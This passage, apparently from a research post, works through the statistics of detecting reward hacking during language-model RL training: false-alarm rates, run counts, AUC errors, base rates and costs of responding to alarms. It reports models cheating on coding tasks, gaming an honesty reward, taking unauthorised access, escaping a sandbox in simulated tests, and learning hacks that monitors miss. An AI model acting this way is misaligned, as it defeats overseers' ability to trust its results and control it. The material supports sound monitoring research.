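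A false alarm also takes up time. *Epileptic Seizure Prediction Using CSP and LDA for Scalp EEG Signals* measures how much of a patient's normal time passes under a false warning. With the intervals above, a false alarm keeps a developer waiting for up to 80 steps, or 40% of a 200-step run. Two signals with the same number of false alarms can therefore keep a developer waiting for different lengths of time if one needs a much longer occurrence period.

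To avoid counting one warning many times, *Comparison between epileptic seizure prediction and forecasting based on machine learning* allows for a refractory period after each alarm, during which another can't fire. Its false-alarm rate is

rate = false alarms / (clean time − false alarms × refractory period)

Four false alarms in 1,000 clean steps, each followed by a 50-step refractory period, give a rate of 4/800, or 0.005 per step. An alarm that fired at random at this rate would still catch some hacking runs by luck. The probability that it fires at the right time for a given onset is approximately

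P = 1 − exp(−rate × occurrence period)

With a 60-step occurrence period, P is about 26%. If a signal with this false-alarm rate catches three of five hacking runs, a random alarm would do at least as well 11% of the time. If it catches four, the chance is about 2%.

Seizure researchers also test alarms against chance by moving the onsets. *EEG epilepsy seizure prediction* shifts each seizure to a random time within the seizure-free recording and checks whether the alarms still seem to predict it. This test would be too easy for a reward hacking signal to pass, because hacking often begins at similar steps within a recipe. Even an alarm at a fixed step could predict the real onsets better than onsets scattered randomly over the run. The shuffled-run check avoids this problem because it uses only real onsets.

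## How many training runs does a verdict need?

An alarm that fires in one clean run out of three would still stay silent in five clean runs 13% of the time, so five silent runs don't establish that its false-alarm rate is low. Saving more checkpoints from the same five runs doesn't help, because all the checkpoints in a run are affected by the same chance events, such as the step at which a rollout first found the exploit. Only more runs can show whether the rate is low, and how many are needed depends on the claim being made.

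### Two hundred checkpoints from five runs

Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 checkpoints into nine cells by hack rate and joint PRIME score, an average of 22 per cell. Their most striking result comes from the cell with a low hack rate but a high score. Checkpoints ten steps apart in the same run have similar weights, scores and hack rates, so the checkpoints in that cell could all come from one or two runs in which hacking was about to rise sharply.

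A rough formula gives the number of independent checkpoints that n correlated ones are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of checkpoints per run and ρ is the correlation between checkpoints from the same run. If 200 checkpoints come from five runs and ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 10 independent checkpoints. If ρ is 0.9, they are equivalent to between five and six, barely more than the number of runs.

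Researchers often estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw a random sample from their data, with replacement, recompute the result, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. The uncertainty estimate depends on whether they draw checkpoints or runs. Suppose a signal predicts at each checkpoint whether the hack rate will rise over the next 20 steps, and random guessing would be right half the time.

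| Run | Correct predictions out of 40 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 95% |
| B | 36 | 90% |
| C | 28 | 70% |
| D | 20 | 50% |
| E | 18 | 45% |
| All | 140 of 200 | 70% |

The signal may do no better than guessing, because a 95% t-interval across the five runs extends from 42% to 98%. Resampling the five runs gives a standard error of 9.1 percentage points and an interval from 52% to 88%, which is too narrow because it doesn't allow for how poorly five runs estimate the variation between runs. Resampling the 200 checkpoints gives a standard error of only 3.2 points and an interval from 64% to 76%, which makes the evidence look firmer than it is.

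Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat the training seed as the unit of replication in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They tested each trained model on 200 questions and point out that these are not 200 independent seeds.

Significance tests can go wrong in the same way. *Steering RL Training* compared methods of preventing reward hacking, with three runs per method. It averaged each test problem's results over the three runs, then tested whether the methods differed across problems. With many problems, this test can show convincingly that three particular models differ from three others, but not how a fourth run would turn out.

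In one of those comparisons, the researchers penalised rollouts that a monitor flagged as hacks. None of the three runs hacked when the monitor was a probe that was 80% accurate, but one of three runs hacked with another monitor that was 90% accurate. The researchers suggest that the probe may have been detecting precursors of hacking. But if the two monitors were equally good and one of the six runs hacked by chance, there was a 50% chance that it would be in the second group.

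A single run is sometimes enough. *What Broke & Why* accepts one seed for quantities that many measurements within the run can determine, such as the speed of text generation, but not for a gain of two percentage points from training. By this standard, one run is enough to measure a signal at a given checkpoint, but not to establish that the signal comes before hacking.

### No false alarms in n runs

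The formula for the detection floor also works with runs in place of rollouts. If f is the true false-alarm rate per clean run, setting the chance of no alarm in n independent runs, (1 − f)ⁿ, to 5% gives the upper limit:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Clean runs, all without an alarm | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
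| 299 | just under 1% |

To find the number of runs needed for a given limit, solve for n:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f)

For f = 5% this gives 58.4, so the researcher needs 59 runs. One false alarm among the runs raises the requirement to 93, and two raise it to 124. Mao and colleagues use a stricter two-sided interval, with 2.5% in each tail. For an outcome that occurs in none of eight runs, their upper limit is 36.9%, while the one-sided limit is 31%.

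The same arithmetic applies to detection. A signal that catches five hacking runs out of five may have a true detection rate as low as 55%.

Rejecting a bad signal takes far fewer runs. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, two or more alarms in the first five clean runs would happen 2% of the time. A researcher who sees that can skip the other 54 runs.

All these numbers assume independent runs. Chauhan's autocorrelation alarm never fired in 12 series without hacking, which would put an upper limit of 22% on its false-alarm rate if the series were independent. But if the five difficulty levels under each type of supervision came from the same run, every run contained at least one series with hacking, so there would be no clean runs from which to calculate a limit.

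The limit also applies only to the recipe that produced the runs. Mao and colleagues trained models on random rewards, starting from 12 checkpoints in one stretch of a model's earlier training. The average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 11.8 percentage points to a gain of 26.8, depending on the checkpoint. If false alarms vary as much between recipes, 59 repeats of one recipe could miss high false-alarm rates in others, and a few repeats of many recipes would be a better test.

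### The uncertainty of an AUC

A common approximation for the standard error of an AUC, which Hanley and McNeil published in 1982, uses the AUC itself (A), the number of positives (n₁) and the number of negatives (n₂):

SE² = (A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)) / (n₁n₂)

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ is the chance that two random positives both score higher than the same negative, and Q₂ is the chance that one positive scores higher than two random negatives.

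EleutherAI reported an AUC of 0.90 from two checkpoints, with 6 positives and 10 negatives. Then Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853, so

SE² = (0.09 + 5 × 0.008 + 9 × 0.043) / 60 ≈ 0.0086

and the standard error is about 0.09. Two standard errors in either direction would give a range from 0.71 to 1.09, which is impossible at the top and shows that the approximation is crude for so few cases.

The formula doesn't work for the AUC of 1.00 that EleutherAI reached with a third checkpoint, because it gives a standard error of zero. A better check is to estimate how often a weaker signal would rank all 16 cases correctly. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a signal with a true AUC of 0.90 would do so about one time in eight, and one with a true AUC of 0.85 about one time in twenty.

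That still treats the 16 cases as independent, but all six positives came from one trained model. If the correlation is 0.5 among the positives and among the negatives, each group carries about as much information as two independent cases, and the standard error at an AUC of 0.90 doubles to about 0.19. A researcher would need about 21 hacking runs and 21 clean runs to reduce it to 0.05.

### Runs that never reach onset

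Some runs end before hacking begins. In Prime Intellect's experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model whose prompt allowed it to optimise for any scoring pattern had not reached onset when training stopped at step 100. Statisticians call this a *censored* observation, because we know only that onset, if it happens at all, comes after step 100.

Deng and colleagues set the onset of these runs to the final step. This makes onset look earlier than it is, because the true onset comes after that step or never. It doesn't affect their medians as long as every run of a recipe has the same length and more than half reach onset. For a slower recipe, where fewer than half do, the median would be the length of the run. If that happened with any of the task orders they chose with SimHack, the real delay was longer than the 96.6% they report.

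A survival curve avoids the problem by estimating the share of runs still without hacking at each step. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts a run until observation ends and then removes it without assuming an onset. In this invented example, runs A, B and D reach onset at steps 80, 110 and 150. Run C crashes at step 120 and run E ends at step 200, both without hacking.

| Step | Runs still observed and not yet hacking | Onsets | Estimated share without hacking |
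|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 110 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 150 | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |

Only runs D and E remain at step 150, so one onset halves the estimate. The curve first falls below 50% there, so the estimated median onset is at step 150. Dropping the two censored runs would give a median of 110, and counting their final steps as onsets would give 120.

Survival methods can also test a signal using hacking and clean runs together. Suppose the alarm fires at step 50 in run A, step 100 in run D and step 120 in run E. Before any alarm, the five runs had a total of 500 steps without hacking and one onset, a rate of 0.2% per step. After an alarm, they had 160 such steps and two onsets, a rate of 1.25% per step. This sixfold difference may partly reflect timing, because steps after an alarm tend to come late in training, when hacking is more likely anyway.

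A fairer comparison looks only at runs that have reached the same step, as Cox regression does. At step 80, one of the five runs had an alarm, and that run started hacking. At step 110, one of the four remaining runs had an alarm, but a different run started hacking. The first onset supports the signal, the second counts against it, and the third is uninformative because both remaining runs had alarms by step 150.

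These methods assume that the reason a run stopped is unrelated to how close it was to hacking. A developer who stops every run when the alarm fires violates that assumption and will never find out which alarms were false. A study therefore has to let runs continue after the alarm.

### Searching until something works

A researcher who tries many signals will eventually find one that separates the available runs by chance. With five hacking runs and five clean ones, a useless signal has one chance in 252 of ranking every hacking run above every clean run, which is a perfect AUC. Trying 20 signals with five smoothing windows each, with and without the trend, makes 200 variants. If all 200 were useless and independent, the chance that at least one would get a perfect AUC would be 55%. The real chance is lower because variants of the same signal resemble one another. If they amount to 20 independent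 signals, it is about 8%.

Trying several alarm thresholds makes the problem worse when the researcher reports a lead time or false-alarm rate instead of an AUC. Beigi and colleagues do not report testing their 0.35 threshold on new runs. EleutherAI, to its credit, tried only a 10% onset threshold. But it tried more elaborate prediction methods before settling on a simple slope, and found that they involved more choices without predicting better.

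One remedy is to correct for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the signal is useless. The Holm correction compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. With 200 variants, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.00025. Five hacking and five clean runs can't produce a p-value below 1/252, about 0.004, so even a perfect AUC would fail. With eight runs of each kind, a perfect AUC has a p-value of about 0.00008 and passes.

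Mao and colleagues applied this correction within groups of related tests and also across all 290 tests. They caution that it covers only those tests, not the choices they made earlier after looking at results. In an exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs, groups of four and eight rollouts led to large gains about equally often. A later set of 55 runs showed a sharper difference between the two sizes, but they decline to generalize from it.

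The more reliable remedy is to choose the signal, window and threshold on one set of runs and test them once on another. Each run has to be entirely in one set, because neighbouring checkpoints from the same run would otherwise end up in both. Keeping each recipe entirely in one set is an even stricter test.

It also helps to decide in advance what would count as success. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) set a target before using reinforcement learning to repair faults in a Greek-language model. The model's compliance with an instruction to think in English rose by 9.1 percentage points, which they report as short of that target.

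### How much repeated runs differ

The results of training agents in simulated environments can depend on the random seed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the two learning curves looked like the results of different algorithms (p = 0.0016). In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas and colleagues (2018) used power analysis to calculate how many seeds are needed to detect a difference of a given size. Agarwal and colleagues (2021) recommended reporting intervals from resampled runs instead of single averages.

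Changing the seed can greatly affect one measure of a language model's behavior and leave another unchanged. In recent work, Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned one configuration three times on example answers, changing only the seed. The accuracy scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which was larger than every effect of data or training method they had been trying to explain. Yet all three models reasoned in Greek, as intended.

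For a comparison between two methods, their power calculation is

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds, Δ is the difference to detect, and n is the number of seeds per method. The constants correspond to a 5% false-positive rate and a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. With σ = 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points requires about 11 seeds per method, and one of 3.2 points about 40. Even these numbers are uncertain, because three runs say little about σ. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for σ runs from about 2 to 28 points.

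Results were much more stable in other studies. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs averaged 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5 over six mathematics benchmarks. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on code with three seeds. The standard deviation of final accuracy was at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.

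Final accuracy may be a poor guide to the timing of hacking, however, because it averages over many tasks after long training, while onset can depend on when a few rare rollouts occur. Runs can diverge sharply when what training reinforces depends on chance, as in Mao and colleagues' experiment with random rewards. Of eight runs from the same starting checkpoint, which had 13.5% accuracy, four reached between 59% and 77.5%, while the other four gained at most a few points on average. Three runs picked at random from those eight would all be successes or all be failures one time in seven.

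In Deng and colleagues' data, the median onset of five runs differed from that of five others by 23.5% on average. If onsets are roughly normally distributed, a single run's onset has a standard deviation of about 40% of the median, or 40 steps when the median is step 100. The difference ranged from 9% to 45% across the seven recipes where it wasn't zero, so no single number of runs suits every recipe.

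Lead times may vary less if the alarm comes earlier in runs that hack earlier. Comparing two alarms on the same runs removes the variation in onset and the factor of 2 in the power formula. If the difference between a precursor's lead and an output check's lead has a standard deviation of 20 steps, detecting an average advantage of 15 steps takes about 19 hacking runs, and detecting an advantage of 10 steps takes about 42.

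### What a study would cost

Deng and colleagues' runs with the 4-billion-parameter model took about 49 GPU-hours each on Nvidia A100 chips. At that rate, 59 clean runs would take about 2,900 GPU-hours, or a month on one machine with four GPUs. The runs in *Steering RL Training* used the same model on newer H200 chips and took about 12 GPU-hours each, so 59 of them would take about 710 GPU-hours.

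A fuller study might use 10 hacking and 10 clean runs to choose the signal and threshold, then 20 hacking and 59 clean runs to test them. At 49 GPU-hours each, the 99 runs would take about 4,900 GPU-hours, not counting the compute needed to measure the signal. That is a little over half of the roughly 9,000 GPU-hours that Deng and colleagues used for their 325 runs, so a well-funded laboratory could run the study. Several groups could also test their signals on the same runs, as long as they correct for the number of signals tested.

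Deng and colleagues plan to release their data, which record every rollout, its reward and whether it was a hack. Anyone could then test signals that use only the model's outputs, such as answer length, without training a model. Testing signals that use activations or direct questions requires the models themselves, and the dataset as described contains no saved checkpoints. All 325 runs had an open loophole, so the data can't replace runs with the loophole closed.

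### Can smaller models stand in?

Smaller models would make these numbers of runs much easier to reach. Deng and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter runs took about 13 GPU-hours each, so 59 would take roughly 785. Prime Intellect's 1-billion-parameter runs each cost $0.64 and took half an hour, so 59 would cost about $38.

The best evidence for using small models is that SimHack, fitted to the 0.6-billion-parameter runs, predicted typical onset well in the 4-billion-parameter model. But that result covers only the timing of one known hack in one model family, and a signal may not carry over between model sizes as well. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the PRIME experiments never developed a high joint score, so 59 runs of it without an alarm would be weak evidence about the 14-billion-parameter model, which might explain exploits even in clean runs.

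Even the order in which recipes start hacking can change with size. Prime Intellect's "silver" experiment compared three prompt conditions at two sizes.

| Prompt | Onset, 1 billion parameters | Onset, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Do not write about metals or metallic colors | 41 | 53 |
| You may optimise for any scoring pattern | 51 | none by step 100 |
| No system prompt | 64 | 66 |

With the permissive prompt, the smaller model hacked earlier than it did with no prompt, while the larger model hacked later or not at all. Each entry is a single step count, so chance may explain the reversal.

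Differences between models of similar size also matter. In Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzle, the true reward levelled off when cheating began in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but fell in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. An alarm triggered by a falling true reward could work for the second pair and fail for the first. Mao and colleagues found differences even between checkpoints of the same model. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs, under the same training with correct rewards.

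Small models are therefore most useful for eliminating signals. If an alarm fires in several of the first clean runs of a small model, the alarm's designers have a problem to fix before they pay for runs of a larger one. If it never fires in 59 clean runs, they still need clean runs of the larger model, and ten of those without an alarm would put an upper limit of 26% on the false-alarm rate.

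## How much is an alarm worth when hacking is rare?

How often an alarm is right depends on the *base rate*, the share of all runs in which hacking occurs, as well as on the false-alarm rate. So a developer can't work it out from 59 clean runs without an alarm, even though those are enough to limit the false-alarm rate to 5%.

Suppose that 2% of training runs hack. An alarm catches 90% of them and also fires in 5% of clean runs. In 1,000 runs, the counts would be:

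| | Hacking runs | Clean runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alarm | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are right. Studies with planted exploits usually have much higher base rates of hacking. If half of the 1,000 runs hacked, the same alarm would fire in 450 hacking runs and 25 clean ones, so 95% of alarms would be right. The precision in a planted test therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary training, even if the detection rate and the false-alarm rate do.

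Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line if we write the probabilities as odds:

odds of hacking after an alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.90/0.05, or 18. A base rate of 2% means the odds of hacking are 1 to 49, so an alarm raises them to 18 to 49, a probability of 27%. The likelihood ratio of no alarm is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, which lowers the probability of hacking from 2% to 0.2%.

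Computer security researchers ran into this problem much earlier. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that under reasonable assumptions the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system. One example in the article is a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Likewise, in the training example, catching every hacking run instead of 90% of them would raise the precision from 27% to 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 65%.

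### Precision and recall

A ROC curve looks the same at every base rate, because its detection rate is calculated only from hacking runs and its false-alarm rate only from clean ones. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that this can mislead readers when one group is much larger than the other. If clean runs far outnumber hacking runs, a false-alarm rate that looks small on the plot, such as 5%, can produce more false alarms than there are hacking runs. A precision-recall plot shows the share of alarms that are correct against the share of hacking runs that the alarm catches.

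The table gives four thresholds for one invented signal. The first three columns contain everything that a ROC curve would show.

| Alarm threshold | Hacking runs caught | Clean runs with an alarm | Precision, base rate 50% | Precision, base rate 2% | Precision, base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 98% | 20% | 83% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Low | 90% | 5% | 95% | 27% | 1.8% |
| High | 70% | 1% | 99% | 59% | 6.5% |
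| Highest | 50% | 0.2% | 99.6% | 84% | 20% |

When the base rate of hacking is 50%, precision is good at every threshold, so a developer has little reason to choose a high one. But at a base rate of 2%, the threshold determines whether most alarms are correct.

Researchers who plant exploits can still draw a useful precision-recall curve. They measure the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f as usual, then calculate the precision for the base rate π that they expect in ordinary training:

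precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

This takes no extra training runs, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of f. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.2%, as the bottom row assumes, would take about 1,500 clean runs without an alarm.

### A base rate needs a unit

The base rate of hacking depends on what we count. Suppose that a run has 200 steps of 256 rollouts, with 16 rollouts per task, and that each rollout independently has a 0.06% chance of being a hack. The base rate is then 0.06% if we count rollouts, and about 1% if we count groups of 16 that contain a hack. If we count runs with at least one hack, it is practically 100%, because a run has about 31 hacks on average. If we count runs that reach a hack rate of 25%, it is zero.

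Published figures use several of these units. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives rates from the company's own reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an audit of its training environments, the tasks and graders that a model trains on. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, covers evaluations of OpenAI's o3 after training. The number-puzzle experiments of Khalifa and colleagues give a rate per trained model, but with a planted exploit.

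| Unit | What counts | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rollout, coding agents | Cheating that earned reward | about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1; 0.12–0.44% for earlier models | Anthropic |
| Training rollout, coding agents | Any attempt to cheat | roughly 20–28% | Anthropic |
| Environment, computer use | Rewarded hacking or left a way to hack | around half | Anthropic |
| Environment, whole production mix | Hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration | over 10% | Anthropic |
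| Evaluation attempt, HCAST tasks | Hacking by o3 | 0.7% | METR |
| Evaluation attempt, one RE-Bench task | Hacking by o3 | 100% | METR |
| Trained model, planted exploit | Learned to hack | 2 of 8 | Khalifa and colleagues |

Mythos 5.1 attempted to cheat roughly 300 times as often as it earned reward by cheating, so the definition of a hack matters as much as the unit. Anthropic's low figure also covers only one kind of cheating, in which the model gets answers, reference solutions or hidden tests from outside the task's materials. A language model did the labelling, and its false positives can't exceed the 0.06% it flagged, but it may have missed many more hacks than that.

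Hack rates in planted tests are often far higher. The 25% rate for GPT-OSS-20b in EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment is roughly 400 times the rate of rewarded cheating for Mythos 5.1. This difference greatly affects how often a detector's flags are right. One of the better judges in RH-Detect wrongly flags 2.2% of honest rollouts. If a judge with that false-positive rate caught 90% of hacks, 93% of its flags would be right at a hack rate of 25%, but only 2.4% would be right at a hack rate of 0.06%.

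The denominator can also change within a single dataset. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites an audit by the software company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. An auditing model judged that in 63% of the successful solutions, Claude had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Those solutions would be a smaller share of all 731 attempts.

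Averages can also hide concentrated hacking. METR found hacking more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, where the model could see the whole scoring function, as on HCAST. Rewarded cheating on coding tasks stayed roughly level throughout Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 training run, so those tasks had no onset in the usual sense. In a small fraction of the same run's tasks, the model saw a login screen, had no password, and was rewarded for guessing one. If 1% of environments had a hack rate of 40% and the rest had none, the overall rate would be only 0.4%.

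The 2% in the opening example is the share of ordinary training runs in which hacking took over, and none of these figures measures that. The result from Khalifa and colleagues, two models out of eight, is the closest in form, but it is compatible with a base rate anywhere from 3% to 65%. Over that range, the precision of the example alarm runs from about 36% to 97%.

A developer might do better by raising alarms for each environment instead of for the whole run. If 10% of environments reward hacking, an alarm with the same likelihood ratio of 18 would be right 67% of the time. Anthropic's figure of over 10% includes faults unrelated to hacking, so the share of environments that reward hacking may be lower. Researchers would also have to measure the detection and false-alarm rates again, because a single environment produces far fewer rollouts than a full run.

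### When to act on an alarm

How high the precision has to be depends on what the developer does when the alarm fires. Let F be the cost of responding to a false alarm. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning the loss that a response would have prevented, minus the cost of that response. If the probability of hacking after the alarm is p, responding has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of pM. Responding is cheaper when

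p / (1 − p) > F / M

The left side is the odds of hacking after the alarm, which Bayes' rule gives as the likelihood ratio times π/(1 − π). The developer should therefore act when

likelihood ratio > (F / M) × (1 − π) / π

Suppose that unnoticed hacking wastes 1,000 GPU-hours, that pausing to inspect some rollouts costs 10, and that stopping a healthy run costs 500.

| Response | Likelihood ratio needed, base rate 2% | Likelihood ratio needed, base rate 50% |
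|---|---|---|
| Inspect samples | 10/1,000 × 49 = 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Stop the run | 500/1,000 × 49 = 24.5 | 0.5 |

The alarm has a likelihood ratio of 18, which justifies inspecting the run at a base rate of 2%, but not stopping it. At a base rate of 50%, it justifies both. A developer who copied the stopping rule from a planted test would stop too many healthy runs.

The total costs for 1,000 runs at a 2% base rate show how much this matters. They use the four thresholds from the precision-recall example and assume that an inspection always finds the problem if there is one.

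| Policy | Cost if the response is to inspect | Cost if the response is to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Never respond | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Respond in every run | 9,800 | 490,000 |
| Lowest threshold | 2,360 | 98,400 |
| Low threshold | 2,490 | 26,500 |
| High threshold | 6,100 | 10,900 |
| Highest threshold | 10,020 | 10,980 |

Stopping the run at the low threshold, where 27% of alarms are right, is worse than ignoring the signal altogether. If alarms trigger inspections instead, the lowest threshold is best, even though 91% of its alarms are false. Moving from the low threshold to the lowest raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 15, a ratio of 0.53. This is just above the 0.49 needed to justify an inspection.

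So low precision is a weak objection to an alarm that only leads someone to read a few rollouts. With o3, for example, METR used two filters that both had a very high false-positive rate, and people then reviewed the attempts the filters selected.

Random inspection can replace an alarm if the fault is common enough. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a different fault that let the reward depend on the model's private reasoning in 8% of environments. Its author speculates that auditing 100 random samples would probably have caught it. If each sample came from a random environment, the chance of missing the fault would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. But at a hack rate of 0.06%, 100 random rollouts would have only a 6% chance of including a hack, so when hacks are rare a developer needs some signal to choose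 which rollouts to read.

An inspection is less useful after a very early alarm, because there may be nothing to find yet. If the hack rate is 1% when the alarm fires, 50 random rollouts contain a hack only about 40% of the time. The inspection then prevents an average loss of about 400 GPU-hours per hacking run instead of 1,000, and the likelihood ratio an alarm needs to justify inspection rises from 0.49 to about 1.2. The example alarm still easily exceeds that threshold. But an inspection that finds no hacks doesn't prove the alarm was false.

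Reviewers can also dismiss correct alarms as false positives. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had done this, which left flawed environments in training for longer. If reviewers dismissed a third of the correct alarms in the example, the effective detection rate would fall from 90% to 60%.

The harm from a miss is harder to estimate. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward for honesty. The company returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, losing three days of training. After models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports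 that OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. A two-week pause is justified only if it could prevent something worse than a three-day rollback.

The case for stopping the run depends on harm that lasts after the run ends. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to hacking. In simulated tests, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, which it had not done to the same degree before this training. If harms like these raised the loss assigned to a miss from 1,000 to 10,000 in the example, stopping the run would require a likelihood ratio of only 2.45, which the alarm would meet. Two developers with the same signal and base rate can therefore reasonably respond differently.

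### Time to respond

To prevent hacking, an alarm must come early enough for the developer to respond:

usable lead = lead time − response time

Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI monitoring tools that are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and to pause the work automatically if nobody can resolve the alert in that window. At the pace of the runs in *Steering RL Training*, 30 minutes is about 33 steps. A lead of 40 steps, like the one for the joint PRIME score, would leave seven steps to spare, and a lead of 17 steps would be too short. If each step took ten minutes, as it might with a much larger model, 30 minutes would be three steps. Researchers should therefore convert lead times into hours before comparing them with response times.

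Short lead times also reduce the value of correct alarms. If only 60% of the 18 correct alarms in the opening example come early enough, about 11 of the 67 alarms are useful, or 16% instead of 27%. The expected benefit of stopping falls in the same proportion, so the required likelihood ratio rises from 24.5 to about 41.

A developer can respond faster by letting the alarm pause the run automatically, but then every false alarm leaves the chips idle until someone clears it. The system described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead pages people who can stop the work if they think it necessary.

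An alarm that comes too late to prevent hacking may still be useful if the developer saves checkpoints. With a checkpoint every 20 steps and an alarm 30 steps after onset, rolling back loses at most about 50 steps of training, plus whatever is lost while people respond. Lead time matters more when a rollback can't undo the damage, for example if the model has already acted on systems outside the training environment.

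### A second check

A developer can raise precision by acting only when a second check confirms the alarm. Suppose the second check also catches 90% of hacking runs and fires in 5% of clean ones, and its errors are independent of the first alarm's. It then confirms about 16 of the 18 correct alarms and two or three of the 49 false ones. Precision rises from 27% to 87%, while the share of hacking runs caught falls from 90% to 81%. Each check has a likelihood ratio of 18, so the combined ratio is 18 × 18 = 324, which is more than enough to justify stopping the run.

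Two signals help much less if they respond to the same thing. For example, both might rise when answers get longer, whether or not the model is hacking. Suppose the second check still fires in 5% of all clean runs, but fires in half of the clean runs where the first signal has raised a false alarm. Suppose it also confirms 95% of the correct alarms.

| After the first alarm | Independent check | Correlated check |
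|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms confirmed, out of 18 | 16.2 | 17.1 |
| False alarms confirmed, out of 49 | 2.5 | 24.5 |
| Likelihood ratio of the second check | 18 | 1.9 |
| Precision after both | 87% | 41% |

The two versions of the second check would look identical if measured alone. Researchers can tell them apart only by recording which clean runs set off each signal. That takes many clean runs, since 59 would produce only about three false alarms from each signal.

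A check that uses different evidence may not add much either. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in coding, found that a language-model judge was highly effective on clear-cut cases and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. In Anthropic's investigation of the unauthorised access, one kind of monitor would have missed an incident because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which described the environment as a simulation. Such a monitor can't independently check a signal based on the same reasoning.

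Requiring two checks to agree also loses real cases. METR compared two filters on attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one that flagged unusually high scores and one that used a language model. The score filter found three hacks and the language model filter found four, for a total of five different hacks. Only two set off both filters, so requiring agreement would have kept 40% of the known cases. If the filters were independent, a standard estimate of the true total would be 3 × 4 / 2, or six, so there was probably one hack that neither filter found. If the filters tended to miss the same hacks, the total would be higher.

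Anthropic used two stages on a much larger scale when it searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases of unauthorised access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Those incidents involved seven evaluation runs, so if each run had one transcript, about one in 1.3 million flagged transcripts came from them. To leave people no more than about 100 false flags to read, Claude could wrongly flag at most one in 92,000 of the transcripts it reviewed.

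The second stage can't recover anything the first one discards. An earlier search missed the fourth incident because it was limited to about 141,000 transcripts, and the incident's transcript was not among them. The first stage should therefore use a low threshold, and the later stages should remove the false alarms.

All these calculations assume that the alarm isn't used in the reward, because METR warns that penalising the hacks a monitor catches also encourages hacks it can't detect.
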